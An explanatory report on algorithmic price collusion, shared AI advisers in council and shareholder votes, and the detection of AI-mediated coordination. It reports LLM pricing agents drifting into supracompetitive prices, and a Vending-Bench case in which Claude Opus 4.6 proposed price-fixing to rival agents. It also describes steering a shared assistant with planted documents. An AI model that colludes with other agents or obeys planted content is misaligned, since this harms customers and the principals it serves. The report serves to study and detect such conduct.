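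new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation).

α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the latest result gets. The programs set prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. They started with no information about demand, could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Differences in the sellers' costs and random changes in demand reduced the gain only modestly.

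High prices alone do not prove that the programs had learned to retaliate, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. The researchers therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, in one example by about 13 per cent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. In most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent.

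The profit gain also fell to 0.16 when the researchers reduced δ from 0.95 to 0.35, and was small when the programs had no memory of past prices. Both results fit the theory, since short-sighted sellers have little reason to care about retaliation, and sellers that can't remember past prices can't retaliate.

The main objection is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes a round. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But training against one opponent transferred poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues matched the trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though that would still be a long time for a shop that changes its prices once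 a day.

The simulated market was also much simpler than most real ones, with a few sellers who had constant costs and could see every price. When an extra seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 0.60 and undercutting was often profitable. The experiments did not include lasting changes in one firm's costs. In a real market, a seller may not know whether a rival cut its price because its costs fell or to take customers, and so may not know whether to retaliate.

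### Evidence from petrol stations and flats

German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, which gives pricing software plenty of data and lets rivals monitor one another almost perfectly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after such software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

Stations did not disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often each one adjusted its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these patterns changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met that test. Most of the changes came in the middle of 2017, which makes the method more believable.

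Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new software for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them.

Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, report that by this method adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Stations without a local competitor saw no measurable increase in margins, although better forecasts should have helped them too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Margins were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. In those markets, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

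Better forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern, which resembles the retaliation in the simulations. But the researchers could not see which software each station used, so they cannot say whether margins rose because neighbours shared a vendor or because different programs had learned to respond to one another. The method may also have misclassified some stations.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied rent-setting software of the kind RealPage sells in the United States. They found that when local demand was strong, rents rose more in buildings that used the software than in others, and when demand was weak, they fell more. A landlord with better forecasts would do the same without any coordination. To look for coordination, they estimated how tenants respond to rents, then compared two explanations of landlords' rents. In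 one, each landlord maximised the profit from its own buildings. In the other, landlords using the same software set rents as if to maximise their combined profit. The second explanation fitted the data better.

That is useful evidence about a shared vendor, which the German study could not provide, but it depends on the researchers' model of tenants' preferences and landlords' costs. If the model omits something that makes these buildings more attractive to tenants, ordinary pricing could look like coordination. The test also cannot show whether the landlords agreed to anything.

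Pricing that responds more closely to demand can harm customers when one vendor supplies several rivals. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), Harrington modelled a vendor that designs a pricing program to maximise its own profit from sales of the program, while each firm decides separately whether to buy. The vendor does not try to organise a cartel, and competition is no weaker overall. But it designs the program to vary prices more with demand than would be best for customers, which harms them and benefits the firms. By this account, the sharper rises and falls in rents that Calder-Wang and Kim observed may do some harm.

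### Language models with ordinary instructions

Language models largely avoid the problem of slow learning because they can set prices without first being trained in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Fish and colleagues put two agents running on GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program, and the agents could not send messages.

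The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. In the profit-focused version, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the sales-focused version, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused one raised them further and brought profits close to the monopoly level. With the sales-focused version, the average price was $1.69, compared with a competitive price of $1.47, and the profit gain works out at about 0.55.

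When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version of the instructions, all agreed that undercutting usually sells more, so the difference did not come from what they knew. But agents with the profit-focused instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such text affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. These effects are small, and the researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but they suggest that the written plans influenced the prices.

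There is less evidence that the agents punished one another. When a competitor's price was $1 lower, agents with the profit-focused instructions charged only about 10 cents less in the next round, on average, and agents with the sales-focused instructions charged about 2 cents less. Calvano and colleagues' programs retaliated much more strongly. The language models may have kept prices high partly because they predicted that a price cut would start a price war, whether or not it would have.

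Small changes in wording could also have unexpected effects. In another test, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive. But the average price hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. This makes it hard for a firm to predict what its instructions will do. Asking the model doesn't help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

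The results extend beyond GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit gain works out at about 0.43. That is well above zero but below GPT-4's gain with the same instructions, so the more capable model did not collude more successfully. In related work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

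Firms can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models chose how much of each of several products to sell, instead of setting prices. The agents divided the market, so each faced less competition in the products it concentrated on.

### Which differences between rivals matter

In most of these experiments, the competing agents were identical or nearly so. Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices would survive if the agents differed. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in a market with the same demand and costs as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. They ran each setup ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run counted as settled and ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds.

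The instructions set δ to 0.95 for patient agents and to 0 for short-sighted agents, for whom only the current round's profit mattered. When both agents were short-sighted, they charged the competitive price of $1.47. The table shows the results for the other pairs.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
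| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One with the rival's price history, one without | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that had stopped learning | $1.51 (lowest price at the end) | 2% | Did not settle |
| Language model and Q-learning program that was still learning | $1.58 (lowest price at the end) | 8% | Did not settle |

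Agents coordinated less when they differed in patience or in the data they could see. The short-sighted agent undercut its patient competitor, which then charged less than it would have against another patient agent. When one agent could not see its competitor's past prices, it kept its price at about $1.60 and did not respond when the other tried charging more. The other agent eventually undercut it.

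These percentages understate the remaining harm. Under the study's demand formula, if both sellers charge 22 per cent above the competitive price, the profit gain is about 0.9. The 10 per cent rise gives about 0.5, and the 7 per cent rise about 0.36. So even pairs that differed in patience or data kept a substantial part of the available extra profit.

A difference in model size hardly lowered prices. The larger model had about 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the smaller one had 14 billion. In the run Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. Prices took more than twice as long to settle as they did for two identical models, but the difference in ability helped steady the high price by making one agent the leader and the other the follower.

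Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented stable coordination most effectively. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a variety of algorithms in a market can protect competition, because a Q-learning program does not respond to a language model's attempts to raise prices. But coordination may also have failed because the Q-learning programs had trained against each other and then met a new opponent for at most 1,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues found that coordination also collapsed when Q-learning programs met new opponents of their own kind, and took much longer than 1,000 rounds to recover. A longer experiment might therefore show less protection.

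More sellers also made coordination harder. Three patient agents settled at $2.00 after about 208 rounds and four at $1.63 after 542, while five never settled. Keppo and colleagues report that the five sellers' final price was only 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they compare every result with the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five, which puts the final prices about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above it. The five sellers were still some way above the competitive price, even though their figure uses the lowest price any of them charged at the end of each run.

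### A newer model and a warning not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, running each setup five times. Two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57 per cent above the competitive price. The markup was 36 per cent when the agents differed in patience and 42 per cent when they differed in access to data. The researchers take this as confirmation that differences between agents weaken collusion.

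Some of GPT-5-mini's high and low prices look like mistakes rather than successful strategies. The most profitable price in this market, the one a monopolist would charge, was $1.92, and the two patient agents charged far more. If both charged the average, their profit gain was only about 0.14. The pair with different levels of patience charged $2.00, which gives a profit gain of about 0.97, so mixing the agents lowered prices for customers but probably raised profits. When both agents were short-sighted, they charged about $1.05 for something that cost $1 to supply, and earned roughly a tenth of what they would have earned at the competitive price.

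An explicit instruction to avoid collusion had a large effect on two patient GPT-5-mini agents. They charged about $1.04, which was below the competitive level and left them almost no profit, so a real firm would have little reason to keep such an instruction. When one agent had less data, prices under the same instruction were $1.44, close to the competitive level.

### What happens when rivals share a vendor

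None of these experiments fully tests the effect of a common vendor. Keppo and colleagues' larger and smaller models came from the same family, so their results do not show whether two hotels would compete harder if one used Claude and the other used ChatGPT. The language models also did not pool the sellers' private data the way the guests in Atlantic City say Cendyn's software did. The closest test, on data access, suggests that giving both sellers full information about past prices makes coordination easier, but it did not include competitors' bookings or plans.

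Fish and colleagues also kept the agents' conversations out of the models' later training, so they did not test how much it would matter if a vendor trained its models on its clients' conversations.

They did, however, point to an experiment in which agents had another way to communicate. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models manage vending-machine businesses. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had contacted competing agents and proposed that they all charge the same prices. Fish and colleagues think collusion might therefore be more common in real markets than in their own experiments. One agent's proposal in a simulation is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But if a hotel's pricing agent sent the same proposal to a competing hotel, the managers could hardly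 claim that the two programs had reacted separately to the market.

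## Does a shared AI adviser make separate votes less independent?

If five council members privately consult the same AI model, none of them learns another's view, but a mistake by the model can still affect all five votes. The council then loses some of the benefit of having five people decide instead of one. The loss depends mainly on the model's accuracy and how many members follow it. Whether such votes are also coordinated is a separate question, which US securities regulators have begun to ask about investors who follow the same voting advice.

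### Why independent mistakes help a group

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. It also assumes that votes are independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

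Suppose the council must decide whether closing the library on Mondays would save money, and each of its five members is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five members are right. The majority does better than any one member because members often make mistakes on different questions, so those who are right can outvote those who are wrong. If all five copy one adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, they all make the same mistakes, and the council is right only 70 per cent of the time.

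Now suppose that two members copy the adviser and three judge for themselves. When the adviser is right, the council needs only one of the other three to be right, which has a chance of 0.973. When the adviser is wrong, all three must be right, which has a chance of 0.343. The council is therefore right about 78 per cent of the time:

0.7 × 0.973 + 0.3 × 0.343 ≈ 0.78.

The table shows how often the council is right with this adviser and with a better one.

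| Members who copy the adviser | Adviser right 70% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| One | 84% | 89% |
| Two | 78% | 91% |
| Three or more | 70% | 90% |

Once three of the five members copy the adviser, they form a majority and the other two cannot change the result. But with the better adviser, a council that copies blindly still outperforms five independent members. It does slightly better if three members keep their own judgment and can sometimes correct the adviser.

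Members may also follow the adviser only sometimes. If each of the five follows the 70 per cent adviser on a random half of questions, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. Adding members lowers that figure, because each member is right only 35 per cent of the time when the adviser is wrong, so the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. A very large group can overcome the adviser's mistakes only if each member follows it less than about 29 per cent of the time. Above that level, such a group is right no more often than the adviser.

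Real councils never start with fully independent votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never interact can still cast correlated votes, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. If all five members have read the same misleading staff report, their accuracy as a group is already below 84 per cent, so a shared model may reduce it by less than the table suggests.

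The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether closing the library on Mondays saves money has a correct answer, but how much the town should value its library may not. If a shared adviser sways members on questions of value, the main loss is that the council no longer reflects the differences among residents.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The standard theory comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which models firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. They showed that firms can make worse choices overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any single firm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), also a theoretical paper,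 derives a limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Neither result transfers directly to a council, because firms compete for applicants while council members make one decision together.

Using different models would reduce monoculture less than members might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average in the smaller group, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

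Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Five members who each choose one of the best available models may therefore get less varied advice than five who choose without regard to accuracy.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. The measure is also more relevant when a council chooses among several possible cuts than when it votes yes or no, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. For those votes, we would need to know how often two models are wrong at the same time, which this measure does not capture.

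In another test, closer to a panel's work, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models' departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. But suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these shared departures may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

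The researchers then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. The difference shows how much the models agreed, but not how much of their agreement was mistaken, because employers who judged perfectly would all have rejected the same 75 per cent.

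Models also tend to give similar responses when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each. They scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, with scores near 1 for almost identical text. For 79 per cent of model-request combinations, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

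*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that such scores mean little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

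The critics also found more variety than the original study had described. Jiang and colleagues had seen two main clusters of metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 per cent of 750 responses from 15 newer models used the river, but the rest included many less common images. They could also make responses more varied just by changing the request.

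Neither study compared the models with people. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Together, these studies make it likely that models share some habits and mistakes, but they give no reliable figure for how similar the models' advice on a public decision would be. Two budget memos could score as very similar even if one recommended a cut and the other opposed it.

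None of this research tested whether members of a real council, board or jury follow a model's advice. The number who do matters most in the jury example, where two followers lower the council's accuracy by six percentage points and a third lowers it by another eight. Members may reject a recommendation, or give the model such different instructions that they receive different advice. They may also accept its advice more readily when they are tired or the subject is technical.

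### Investors who follow the same adviser

Shareholder voting is a real, large-scale example of voters sharing advisers. An investment fund may hold shares in hundreds of companies, each of which asks shareholders to vote on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Many fund managers therefore pay a proxy adviser, a firm that researches these proposals and recommends how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, control more than 90 per cent of the market, according to President Trump's executive order *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (Federal Register, 2025).

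In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who directs the Securities and Exchange Commission's investment management division, said that many managers use a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default voting instructions. They can override the default, but he noted that this takes effort. He suggested that clients might worry if a manager's votes on non-routine matters were nearly identical to a proxy adviser's standard positions.

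A US securities law rule may apply to such votes. Investors who act as a group must add their holdings together, and they may have to disclose the total if it passes 5 per cent of a company's shares. Three funds that each own 2 per cent would pass that threshold as a group, with 6 per cent. Members of a group may also have to give up profits from some trades, and the law may bar them from short selling (betting that the share price will fall).

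The SEC has never settled exactly what makes investors a group. In 2023 it declined to adopt a rule on whether they must have an express or implied agreement, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. It instead issued guidance that whether investors form a group depends on all the facts, not only on whether they have an express agreement, because they "may take concerted action or agree informally" (quoted in Thompson Coburn's *Final rules issued amending SEC Schedules 13D and 13G beneficial ownership reporting*, 2023). But the guidance also gave examples of ordinary shareholder discussions that would not create a group.

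According to DLA Piper, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested in December 2025 that coordinated voting through proxy advisers, sometimes called robo-voting, could amount to forming a group. Eight days later, Trump ordered the SEC to analyse whether a proxy adviser serves as "a vehicle for investment advisers to coordinate and augment their voting decisions". Daly repeated the concern in January, speaking only for himself.

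*SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*, by Asaro, Altman and Daniel of the law firm Akin, called this a sharp departure from the SEC's earlier guidance. The three lawyers could not see how two investors could act in concert if neither knew how the other was voting, or even that the other existed. They also expected the industry to challenge any rule that treated a proxy adviser's clients as a group. According to Mayer Brown's *Letter to SEC Chair Atkins on proxy advisor executive order*, Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different objection in February, asking how the executive order on proxy advisers would affect investors' ability to make timely, informed decisions.

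The question appears to remain open in December 2026. New SEC guidance this month mainly concerns whether managers must vote. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that a manager and client may agree that the manager will not vote, or will copy the proportions in which other shareholders voted. Managers may also let the fund's investors state their preferences. On 3 December, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

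Some investors are replacing proxy advisers with AI. Asaro and colleagues mention a prominent financial institution that announced in January 2026 that it would do this for its votes at US companies. Proxy advisers are also moving away from one-size-fits-all recommendations, according to Fortune's *When AI decides how shareholders vote boards need to rethink governance* (2026).

Daly welcomed AI tools because they could judge proposals against each manager's own values at almost no cost. If managers gave a model detailed and different instructions, their votes might become more independent. But if most accepted the same model's default judgment, they would be replacing two dominant advisers with one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even using competing models might not restore all the lost variety.

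*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes to go further by training an AI representative on each shareholder's preferences, so that investors could use the same technology while keeping their own opinions. This may be difficult, because on Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for absent users, opinions that the agents wrote on their own tended to sound alike.

Giving people a choice does not guarantee variety either. Vanguard lets investors in some of its funds choose a voting policy, and more than 500,000 had done so by July 2026. Those holding 38 per cent of these investors' assets chose to side with company boards, and those holding 28 per cent chose the funds' own policy. The investors may well have chosen independently, but two policies still determined the votes attached to about two-thirds of the assets.

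### Coordination, or reading the same newspaper?

The case for tolerating common advice, as the law tolerates shared staff reports, is that people can make the same mistake without coordinating. Jurors all hear the same witnesses, and Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes depend on one shared body of evidence in perhaps every courtroom case. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors may be misled, but nobody would accuse them of coordinating. Much the same is true of a council whose members read the same newspaper.

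The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) that having an influential opinion leader does not by itself determine whether votes are independent. Even if a shared adviser makes the council's votes much less independent, it can improve the council's decisions if it is accurate enough, as the jury example shows.

The newspaper comparison fits best when the model supplies facts. If it gives all five council members the library's Monday staffing costs, they still have to decide what to conclude from them, and one may notice a drawback the others missed. If it recommends closing on Mondays and they accept, the model has also done the reasoning, and their five votes may reflect only one judgment.

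Unlike a newspaper, private chats are also not visible to everyone. Even the members may not realise that they all received the same argument, so they may take their agreement at the meeting as a sign that the case is strong.

Even so, common advice alone is not coordination, which requires people to take account of what others will do. A member who follows a model without thinking about colleagues does not do this. The harm in that case is a less reliable decision and a less substantial public debate. Asaro and colleagues' objection to the group theory therefore seems right for investors who are unaware of one another.

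### What changes when members know

That objection is weaker when members know that their colleagues use the same model. If A knows that B and C usually follow its advice, A can predict their votes by asking it the same question, much as a hotel manager could predict a rival's price. Suppose the model recommends a 5 per cent cut to the library's budget. A might prefer 7 per cent but propose 5, expecting B and C to have received the same figure. If B and C reason in the same way, all three are adjusting to one another by converging on the model's recommendation.

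This is coordination in the ordinary sense, but the law may not treat it that way. No member has sent anything to another, and two people who know they read the same newspaper have not thereby agreed to vote as its editor recommends. Wisconsin's judges would still look for at least a tacit agreement, and under the SEC's guidance there would still have to be concerted action or an informal agreement. Evidence that a member followed the model because the others would, and not because its argument was good, would bring the case closer to meeting either test.

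Knowing where colleagues got their views can also protect a group's judgment. Suppose B and C both argue at the public meeting that Monday closing will save money, and A has no opinion yet. If B and C reached their views independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, they are right about 84 per cent of the time when they agree, assuming that either answer was equally likely beforehand. If both copied the same adviser, which is right 70 per cent of the time, they are right only 70 per cent of the time. If A knows that they copied the same adviser, A can count their agreement as one opinion instead of two.

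### What changes when someone can steer the advice

A shared assistant also gives anyone who wants to influence the vote a single target. A lobbyist who needs three votes would normally have to persuade three people. If three members follow the same assistant's advice, the lobbyist could instead try to plant misleading claims in documents it reads. The vendor, or the clerk who writes the assistant's standing instructions, could influence it more directly.

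Deliberate steering is more dangerous than ordinary error because whoever does it can choose which question the adviser gets wrong. Suppose someone makes it give the wrong answer on Monday closing. If one member copies that answer and the other four judge for themselves, the council is right 65 per cent of the time. With two followers, that falls to 34 per cent, and with three, to zero. The adviser's past accuracy does not protect the council, and a record of being right 90 per cent of the time may be why three members trust it.

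Critics accuse proxy advisers of something similar. Trump's order alleges that they use their power to promote political agendas at investors' expense. This is an accusation rather than a finding, but it shows why the source of shared advice matters as well as its accuracy. A fund manager who follows a biased recommendation in good faith has not joined a plan, even if the votes turn out as the adviser wanted.

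The situation is different if a member of the body steers the advice. Suppose the council's chair can edit the assistant's instructions and tells it to favour a 5 per cent cut. Three colleagues ask it privately what to do, and each receives the chair's position as if it were neutral analysis. The assistant is then relaying one member's view to a quorum rather than giving them all common advice.

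## How could hidden coordination through AI be detected?

Coordination through an AI assistant can be easier to prove than coordination through a person, because the assistant usually keeps a transcript, while a city administrator who carries views from one office to the next may leave no written trace. The transcript only helps if someone obtains it before it disappears. If nobody can, investigators have to test the assistant itself or look for signs of coordination in prices and votes.

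### When officials' chats are public records

Public records laws let residents inspect documents that officials make or receive in the course of public business, unless an exemption applies. North Carolina's law covers both the prompts and the answers when an official uses a chatbot for work, because the official makes the prompts and receives the answers, according to *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), from the University of North Carolina legal blog Coates' Canons.

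North Carolina's public records law arguably covers chats with an AI assistant even when a company such as OpenAI stores them. The city of Charlotte hired the consultancy Ernst & Young, which surveyed council members and kept their answers on its own servers. The city argued that it did not have to release answers it did not possess. In 2023, the state's Court of Appeals disagreed, because the contract let the city demand the data at any time. The case is relevant because the consultancy had collected each member's views, as an assistant with shared memory might. But a city whose staff use free chatbot accounts may have no such contract, and its right to the chats may depend on the account's terms.

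The media lawyer Steve Zansberg wrote in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that no court had published a decision applying public records laws to officials' chats with AI by September 2026. He thinks existing legal principles strongly support disclosure when the chats concern official functions, according to a summary in Reason.

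Officials have responded inconsistently to requests for AI chat logs. The Texas Department of Transportation released many of its employees' chats, but Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats to a television station. The city cited exemptions for work product prepared for elected officials and for deliberation before a decision. In Pennsylvania, the broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, and the governor's office refused on similar grounds. Many state employees' chats will probably stay private after a February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

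The Kentucky Attorney General has reasoned that officials' early thoughts about a document remain exempt from disclosure even after the agency publishes the final version, because releasing them would discourage frank discussion. Brummett (2026) warns in *"Preliminary" by Policy?* that a carefully written AI policy may let Kentucky agencies use this reasoning to withhold their AI chats from the public.

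Exemptions for deliberation may protect the records that an investigator of a walking quorum would need to show that members deliberated in secret. A resident could argue that members should not be able to claim confidentiality for an exchange that the law required them to hold in public. This seems a strong argument when a chat passed views among a quorum, but the resident may need to see the chat before making that argument.

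### What a city manager's logs revealed

In autumn 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions in which officials had worked on laws. He reports in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) that some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

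The logs showed how Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, came to regulate data centres. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT rules proposed in another county and told it to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the council passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised it without knowing who had written it. Nobody told the council about ChatGPT's role before the vote, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review.

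A landowner later proposed a large technology park, and residents objected. Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that Spell had not held a public hearing that state law required. While drafting a reply to residents, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He may have been hiding a violation, or correcting a sentence that he thought gave the wrong impression. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council has since rescinded the ordinance.

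Kingsland shows that people type things to a chatbot that they might leave out of an email, although it is not a case of council members coordinating through an assistant. Coates' Canons describes another example from Washington State, where a city employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "exclude" one software vendor "without explicitly saying so". The employee also asked for requirements that would favour a competitor, which won the $2.7 million contract.

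Such candour could supply the evidence that is hardest to find in an open meetings case. A Texas prosecutor has to prove that a member knew a quorum was involved. If the member had typed "find out whether B and C would go to 7 per cent", the log would nearly prove that knowledge. A Mississippi court could likewise use a log to find that members intended to avoid a public meeting.

One member's log is rarely enough to prove that the assistant relayed information, though. Investigators would want both the chat in which A says that 5 per cent is tolerable and a later chat in which the assistant tells B that a colleague could accept 5 per cent. Even then, A might have told B the figure over lunch, and B might have typed it into the assistant. A retrieval log, which lists the files and past chats that the assistant searched before it answered, could rule this out by showing that the assistant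 had opened A's chat.

### Can people claim that their chats are privileged?

Two federal judges considered this question on 10 February 2026 and reached opposite results. In New York, Judge Rakoff ruled against Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, who had used Claude to outline his possible defence. FBI agents had found the documents when they searched his home.

Rakoff explained his decision a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought the chats were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He held that the separate protection for work product,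 meaning material prepared for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted without instructions from his lawyers.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. He held that litigants who represent themselves can claim work-product protection. Warner had not lost it by using ChatGPT, because only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, waives it. Patti added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", which might help someone argue that a message passed on by an assistant is the member's own.

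The National Association of Attorneys General notes that both cases involved consumer products, so it remains unclear how judges would treat a business system with stronger confidentiality terms. But the disagreement has limited relevance to hidden coordination, because both rulings concern people preparing for a legal dispute. A council member who asks an assistant which cut to the library's budget might pass is not preparing for one, and neither is a hotel manager who asks what to charge next weekend.

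Involving a lawyer could still make AI conversations harder to obtain. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. A council that discussed its budget through its attorney's AI account might therefore claim privilege. A judge should then ask whether the members wanted legal advice or just a private place to bargain.

### Personal accounts and deleted chats

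Officials' work chats with AI are public records even on a personal account, according to guidance from the Washington Secretary of State (*Are generative AI interactions public records?*, 2024) and the Indiana Archives and Records Administration (*Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*). But these chats can be hard to find. Coates' Canons warns that a free chatbot's logs may exist only in a temporary browser file or a personal history that the agency cannot easily export. *Public Records Act Meets AI* (Choi, 2026), which covers California, adds that employees may never have saved the chats.

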